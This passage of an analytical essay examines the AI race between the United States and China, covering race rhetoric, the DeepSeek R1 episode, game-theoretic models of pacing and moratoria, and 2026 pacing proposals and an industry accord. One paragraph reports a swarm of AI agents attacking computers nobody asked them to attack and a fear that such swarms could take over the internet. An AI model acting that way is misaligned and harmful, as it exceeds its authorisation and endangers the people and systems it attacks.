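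Talk of a race can also discredit caution by making it seem to help the other side. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and companies in the United States use the race story strategically to resist rules at home, and that this story reduces international agreements to statements of principle with no force. Invoking the race against regulation is common but doesn't always work. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a Californian bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but he mainly objected that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them. The following year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws also invoked China, and the Senate rejected the ban by 99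 votes to 1.

Talk of a race doesn't seem to have turned the public against caution. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed people in seven countries and found that support for regulating AI was strongest in China, Britain and the United States. On average, respondents preferred safety to innovation and international rules to national ones. The survey didn't test whether talk of a race affects opinion, so support for regulation might have been even stronger without it.

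The third route is through the rival's beliefs. Arbel and Tokson compare it to a security dilemma, in which one country arms to protect itself, another sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. In the earlier example of two players with a risky AGI, each should deploy only if it thinks its rival is more than 65% likely to do so. Suppose two governments each put that chance at 60%, so they wait. Then politicians in one country give speeches about winning at all costs. The other government raises its estimate to 70% and gets ready to deploy. The first government sees this and does the same. The speeches now look accurate, even though the technology hasn't changed. If both governments had started at 20%, the same speeches would probably have done no harm.

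Mistaken beliefs about rivals, such as those about the German bomb and Japan's Fifth Generation project, have started real programmes before. For AI the evidence is thinner. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. She told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one meeting had complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. The participant was describing the effect Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh feared, but this is only one person's remark.

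Official Chinese language has also changed slightly. The five-year plan of March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", whereas the AI Plus programme of the previous August didn't mention AGI. American talk and better models may both have encouraged this change, and the timing can't show which mattered more.

### DeepSeek and the "Sputnik moment"

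On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model at the time. It had apparently taken much less computing power than Americans thought necessary. A week later investors panicked, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day.

The comparison with Sputnik predates R1. Albergotti (2025), in *The real DeepSeek revelation*, recalls that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, called DeepSeek's success the industry's "Sputnik moment" more than two weeks before the panic. The phrase spread after the investor Marc Andreessen wrote on January 26 that "Deepseek R1 is AI's Sputnik moment" (reproduced in Fortune, 2025). On January 27 Schumer repeated it in the Senate and warned that without leadership from Congress "we are going to fall behind" (Congressional Record, *Artificial Intelligence*).

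These people wanted different things. Schumer wanted Congress to do more about AI, while Andreessen had used the threat of Chinese dominance to argue against safety regulation. Trump called R1 a wake-up call for American industry to be "laser-focused on competing to win" (Meyer, 2025). *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he also thought it was good that people were developing faster and cheaper methods. David Sacks said R1 proved that Trump had been right to cancel President Joe Biden's executive order on AI.

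Trump cancelled that order on the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. Much the same is true of several other decisions people associate with the episode.

| Decision | Date in 2025 | Could the Sputnik comparison have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trump cancels Biden's AI order | January 20 | No, Trump had promised this during the campaign |
| Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion data centre programme | January 21 | No, it came before the panic |
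| Trump orders officials to remove barriers to AI and write an action plan | January 23 | No, for the same reason |
| Texas bans DeepSeek's app from state devices | January 31 | Perhaps, but Texas was worried about data security |
| The government requires a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chips to China | April | Perhaps, but it changed its mind in July |
| The AI Action Plan comes out | July | It may have affected the wording |

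In the DeepSeek episode, people used the Sputnik comparison mostly to defend what they already wanted to do, and Congress responded mainly with hearings. The original Sputnik had much larger effects. Within a year of its launch, the United States had set up NASA and the agency that became DARPA, and had passed a law to pay for more science education.

The comparison was also technically poor, because Sputnik did something nobody had done before, while R1 matched what OpenAI had done four months earlier. Tim Fist, of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told a House committee that the analogy was "rhetorically powerful, but technically misleading". A witness from R Street, a free-market think tank, accepted the analogy and told Congress that China had caught up. A year later, Siegler (2026), in *DeepSought*, called R1 a Sputnik moment that "sputtered", though he still thought it had taught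 people something. American companies had kept building expensive data centres.

### The case that there really is a race

American officials still talk about a race. In June 2026 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Economic Club of New York that the "biggest risk" of AI was China getting ahead. Two days later Senator Jim Banks called the contest "a moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, according to *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest* (Quaggin, 2026).

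Rivals do watch each other closely, which is a better argument for calling this a race than comic-book heroes are. Meta reportedly set up special teams to work out how DeepSeek had built R1, and China's state news agency, Xinhua, celebrated R1 as proof that China was now in front. Even a short lead can matter in a war. If American politicians stopped using the word "race" tomorrow, Chinese labs would carry on, and so would American labs, which also compete with each other. If the people who talk about a race profit from it, that is a good reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make those claims false.

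Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, reply that the race is partly a product of the talk. They compared how American officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek in the months after R1. All four groups talked about the Nvidia chips that had trained it, but drew different lessons:

- American officials saw a leak in their export controls.
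- Xinhua's website saw a failed blockade.
- Users of Reddit, an American forum, talked about Nvidia's share price.
- Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese forum, noted that DeepSeek still depended on Nvidia's software.

Liu and Widder conclude that claims about a race lead governments to approve spending and restrictions. People then cite those measures as proof of the race. Their example is the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export limits. DeepSeek did well with it, and officials treated this as a reason for more controls.

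This shows how easily people fit the same fact to opposite stories, but it is weaker evidence that the talk drives the policy. The United States had already banned sales of the H800 in October 2023, well before R1 was released, because it thought the chip was too powerful. Comparing texts also can't show what governments would have done if they had talked differently.

Ó hÉigeartaigh makes a narrower claim that is easier to defend. In a chapter that Rendall and colleagues quote, he says the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He does not deny that Chinese and American companies compete. But people use "the AI race" to mean both this competition and a supposed race between governments. A Chinese model that arrives a few months after an American one can therefore look like evidence of a government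 race, when it mainly shows that Chinese engineers are good at catching up.

Describing the competition as a race hasn't ruled out diplomacy. In May 2026 the two governments were considering official talks on AI, and Bessent was expected to lead them for the United States.

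## What could make competitors slow down

Suppose two governments can each build a superintelligence or wait. If both wait, nothing changes, so each scores 0. If one builds it safely, the builder gains 100 and the other side loses 100. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first. In a disaster, each side loses 900, whoever causes it. The table shows one side's average result when the first superintelligence has a 5% or a 20% chance of causing a disaster.

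| | 5% risk, rival waits | 5% risk, rival builds | 20% risk, rival waits | 20% risk, rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −140 | 0 | −260 |
| Build | +50 | −45 | −100 | −180 |

At 5%, building is better whatever the rival does, so both build and each gets −45 instead of 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like Root's first game of sabotage. At 20%, each side does best by matching what its rival does, so two governments that expect each other to wait have no reason to build. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but could each catch a hare alone.

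Waiting together becomes stable when the chance of a disaster is above W ÷ (W + D), where W is the winner's gain and D is the loss from a disaster. In this example, the threshold is 10%. If a disaster were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns a frontier lab, have both put the risk at 10% or more.

Fear of losing affects how much the two sides need to trust each other. It doesn't appear in this formula because a side can't lose to a rival that is waiting. In the 20% case, a government should build if it thinks its rival is more than 56% likely to build. If the harm from losing were 500 instead of 100, that threshold would drop to 29%.

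The comparison of W with D is the hardest part of the argument to defend. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may think that winning is nearly as good as a disaster is bad, and the threshold then approaches 50%.

### When a moratorium would hold

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, a state that pauses puts safety first and works more slowly, but may still win. A state that races is faster, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of disaster. A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, and each state loses C in a disaster.

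Take two equally capable states in a winner-take-all contest, so W is 1, and suppose a state that races beats one that pauses 82% of the time. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−1.5)) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 1.6.

If the rival races, pausing is still the better choice when

C ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^1.5 − 1) × 0.5 − 1 ≈ 8.9.

The 1.5 measures how much speed a state gains by racing, and the 0.5 is its chance of losing an even contest. Both states therefore race if a disaster is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between these thresholds, each does what it expects the other to do. The thresholds are lower when winning or speed matters less.

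| Two equal states | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, and racing beats pausing 82% of the time | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, but racing beats pausing only 68% of the time | 0.8 | 2.2 |

The last row changes how much speed matters. Roussel and colleagues describe this change as greater uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

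If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused, and a disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then pauses whether or not the other state does. The other state races, because racing against a paused leader raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that C is rising in people's minds, and point to open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are good evidence that experts and the public are worried, but the model depends on what a few leaders believe. One of their examples, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, lasted less than 15 months before Trump cancelled it.

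### Keeping step with safety research

Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms would pace themselves without a government making them. In their model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment and can speed up again later, unlike the firms in *Racing to Ruin*, which can only stop for good.

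Meanwhile a safety threshold advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm at full speed. There is no danger while the best model is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster could end both firms' profits at any time.

Suppose a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability a year, while the threshold rises by half a unit. Each unit a firm gains raises its own profits by about 50% and lowers its rival's by about 40%. If the danger above the threshold is constant, the outcome depends on its hazard rate:

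| Hazard rate above the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Both firms race |
| Between 5% and 25% a year | Both race or both pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above 25% a year | Both firms pace, if they start near the threshold |

Firms that race gain half a unit a year more than firms that pace. When both race, their profits grow by about 5 percentage points a year more than when both pace, which is half the difference between 50 and 40. If the hazard rate is above 5%, that growth is not worth the danger, and each firm would prefer that both pace. But a firm that paces while its rival races gives up 25 points, half of 50, so neither wants to slow down alone unless the hazard rate is above 25%. Faster safety research makes pacing easier because firms give up less speed by pacing. If the threshold rose by 0.8 units a year, the two cutoffs would fall to 2% and 10%.

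A leader that paces itself loses its lead. In the equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, a leader at the threshold moves only as fast as the threshold does, while its rival hurries to catch up. The two then advance together.

Pacing also has to start early enough. Suppose the hazard rate and the discount rate are both 15% a year. For a firm at the threshold, pacing is worth ten years of its current profits and racing is worth five. Two evenly matched firms that are already past the threshold would have to wait for safety research to catch up, and their existing models would remain dangerous while they waited. They will wait if that takes less than about 4.6 years and keep racing if it takes longer.

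Hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can cheat until its rival sees the result. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest delay between building a model and revealing it at which pacing can survive. With the same numbers as before, it works out like this:

| Hazard rate above the threshold | Longest delay that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% a year | None |
| 6% a year | 6 months |
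| 8% a year | 17 months |
| 15% a year | 5 years |
| Above 25% a year | Any delay |

If competitors learned about a new model seven months late, as with GPT-4, pacing would break down at a hazard rate of 6% but not at 8%. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who can see unreleased models would shorten this delay.

The model leaves out harm to everyone else. If the hazard rate is 3% a year, both firms race, even though the rest of the world may think that risk is far too high. The model also assumes the firms know exactly where the threshold is, but real labs don't.

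### One lab's restraint and a rule for all

A common rule is a limit that binds every competitor equally. Gan estimates how much such a rule would slow three AI labs. His model covers the period from AI that can replace a company's programmers to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything. In the model, each lab decides how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable.

A lab will accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. For a racing lab, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is

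Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate of 0.25%. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's final value that goes to the winner. With three labs, a κ of 0.075 and a π of one half, the first term is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%, so the month must remove about 8.3%. Under a common rule it only has to remove 0.25%, because no lab loses ground to a rival and the rule reflects all the danger from going faster, whereas a lab on its own counts only a third of the danger it adds.

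| Who slows down | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 75% |
| One lab cuts its research almost to nothing | 20 for its rivals | 57% |
| All three, by no more than 12 months | 30 | 47% |
| All three, by as much as suits them jointly | 69 | 6% |

The top row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs put half of their compute into research, and chose κ to make the labs in the model do so. The other three rows are the model's results, and they depend on the top one. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%.

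The 69-month rule nearly stops research, leaving it only 0.06% of compute. The labs still finish because Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months whatever they do, which multiplies it nearly 3,000 times by the end. In reality, labs buy many of their chips to race, so a slowdown would probably reduce those purchases too. The 12-month rule is easier to imagine, and in the model it still removes more than a third of the risk.

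One lab's restraint does much less because its two rivals keep going. They cut research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and either could still cause the catastrophe. If the prize mattered less to the labs, a small cut by one could make the others speed up. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't hold either, because each could gain by secretly going faster.

Gan also finds that complete openness would slow the labs as much as a common rule would. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, they would all share one frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab would also be fully exposed to the danger that its research added to. Complete openness goes much further than telling rivals how capable a model is. It would be very hard to achieve, since labs could keep some work private or publish late, and foreign rivals could read everything.

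### Sharing the prize

If rivals race because the winner gets much more than the losers, they could agree to share the prize. In Gan's model, splitting half of it equally among the three labs reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%.

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford proposed a "windfall clause", a company's promise, made in advance, to give away part of any enormous profits. In their illustration, the company pays nothing on yearly profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. With world output at about $120 trillion, a company that made $3 trillion in profit in a year would pay about $370 billion.

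Sharing the prize can reduce the danger, depending on who gets the share. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if two teams think losing is as bad as a disaster, giving part of the prize to strangers changes nothing, because the loser still gets nothing. But if the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, their enmity falls from 1 to 0.5. This lowers the chance of disaster from 67% to 56% in the earlier example where each team knows only its own capability. Bova and colleagues found that firms would benefit from joining a windfall clause in many circumstances, and more often when the contest was more dangerous.

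It would be hard to make the winner pay what it had promised, because a company with a decisive strategic advantage might be too powerful for any court to compel. Ordinary commercial pressure can also undo a promise. OpenAI used to cap its investors' returns and reserve anything above the cap for its nonprofit parent, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made a bolder promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be that project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. In Gan's model, reducing the number of racing labs from three to two lengthens the race from 18 months to 28 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53%.

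OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is close to succeeding is hard to rely on because OpenAI decides which rivals are safe enough and how close they are. A lab that is far behind gives up little by keeping such a promise, while a lab that is nearly level gives up a large chance of winning, unless the winner has agreed to share the prize. Some forecasters now expect AI that can replace researchers in 2027, well within two years, but there is no public sign that OpenAI is about to help Anthropic or Google.

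### The autumn of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Amodei, the head of one of those companies, joined them on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6–12 months.

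Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much from the weak models of the time. He now believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and proposed three steps:

- Labs let outside evaluators work inside them with the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government support where the law requires it.
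- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, especially China.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk soon said they supported pacing, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Altman also put off OpenAI's share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors meanwhile. At this stage, supporting pacing didn't require any of them to slow down unless the others did.

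Trump was less impressed, and two days after the essay he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, September 2026). But after his summit with Xi Jinping, the White House announced on September 25 that the US and China would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that nobody had said which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 didn't limit weapons either, and their first agreement to cap long-range missiles came nine years later.

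On September 29 the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page text asks each company for four layers of control:

- internal monitoring of what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks the monitoring
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board

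Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start", while the White House adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

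Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. It could still make the race safer if the audits led labs to do more safety work. In his model, raising every lab's safety research from 5% of compute to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further if the labs didn't respond by raising capability research from 50% of compute to 75%.

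Trump's tone softened a little in November. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026) quotes him saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026). A legally binding rule for all competitors therefore looked unlikely in the United States for the time being.

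### Fourteen days

On November 30, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still thought stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing. The speed limit would make a lab wait before using a new frontier model to build the next one. Anthropic would start by waiting 14 days.

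In the newsletter article *AI*, Parekh (2026) adds that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to cost much.

A 14-day wait would have a small effect, because the lab can go on using its previous model. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. Waiting 14 days then sets the lab back a little over two days, and waiting 90 days sets it back 15. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delays would be 7 and 45 days. The rule is sensibly designed, since it slows a lab most when AI is improving itself fastest.

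The mathematician Olle Häggström agrees. He had compared the first essay to slowing a car from 90 km/h to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After the sequel, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that there may be only six more generations of Anthropic's models once self-improvement takes off, in which case six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks.

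In Anthropic's defence, even a near-total stop by one lab would achieve only about a quarter of what a common rule would in Gan's model, so a small step that others copy might do more good than a large one that nobody copies. But no rival had matched Anthropic's 14 days when Amodei announced them, and the company called them an experiment.

### Who benefits from a slower race

Karpf objects that all of Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic, which was winning when he made them. A limit on speed can protect whoever is ahead when it begins. Amodei also wants the government to require tests and audits that Anthropic already carries out, so the requirement would cost its rivals more. Other critics, including the investor Ben Horowitz and the writer Cory Doctorow, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies. Horowitz also has an interest, because his firm invests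 in startups.

These objections are fair, but they are more about how to write the rule than whether to have one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader lets its rival catch up, so a rule that held back only the most capable AI models would protect the leader less than one that slowed everybody equally. There is a real conflict over newcomers, however, because regulators normally welcome them, but in Gan's model having more labs makes the race more dangerous.

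Antitrust law is a related obstacle. In the earlier example of two labs racing for a $100 billion prize, coordination left the labs $8 billion better off and doubled everyone else's wait. Competition law exists partly to prevent agreements like that. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government help. American regulators judge joint research and standard-setting case by case, weighing benefits against harm to competition. Gan thinks the law could treat a safety standard or a limit on research differently from an agreement on prices, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Even the accord, in which the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, may raise antitrust concerns.

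Any agreement also needs someone to check it. Enforcing a rule on research requires distinguishing experiments from work for customers, which runs on the same chips. An independent evaluator working inside the lab could probably tell them apart. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have legal authority, while a lab can make its evaluators leave. He also asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so poorly paid evaluators would be tempted to apply for one, while well-paid evaluators would depend on the industry's money. A law that guaranteed the evaluators' access and funded their pay through a levy on all the labs would address much of Karpf's criticism.

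In the sequel, Amodei wants federal rules to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants labs to remain liable for harm they cause carelessly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

The most politically influential objection to slowing down is that China would gain. If American labs took 12 months longer and Chinese labs kept their present pace, an American lead of seven months would become a Chinese lead of five. Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models, so they would probably slow down as well, but nobody knows by how much.

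Amodei wants to keep the chip controls and seek an agreement with Beijing. Mowshowitz supports this approach and thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If the controls lengthen the lead, American labs can spend more time on safety without falling behind. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to think the United States means to win, and in the stag hunt at the start of this section, a government waits only while it thinks its rival is less than 56% likely to build.
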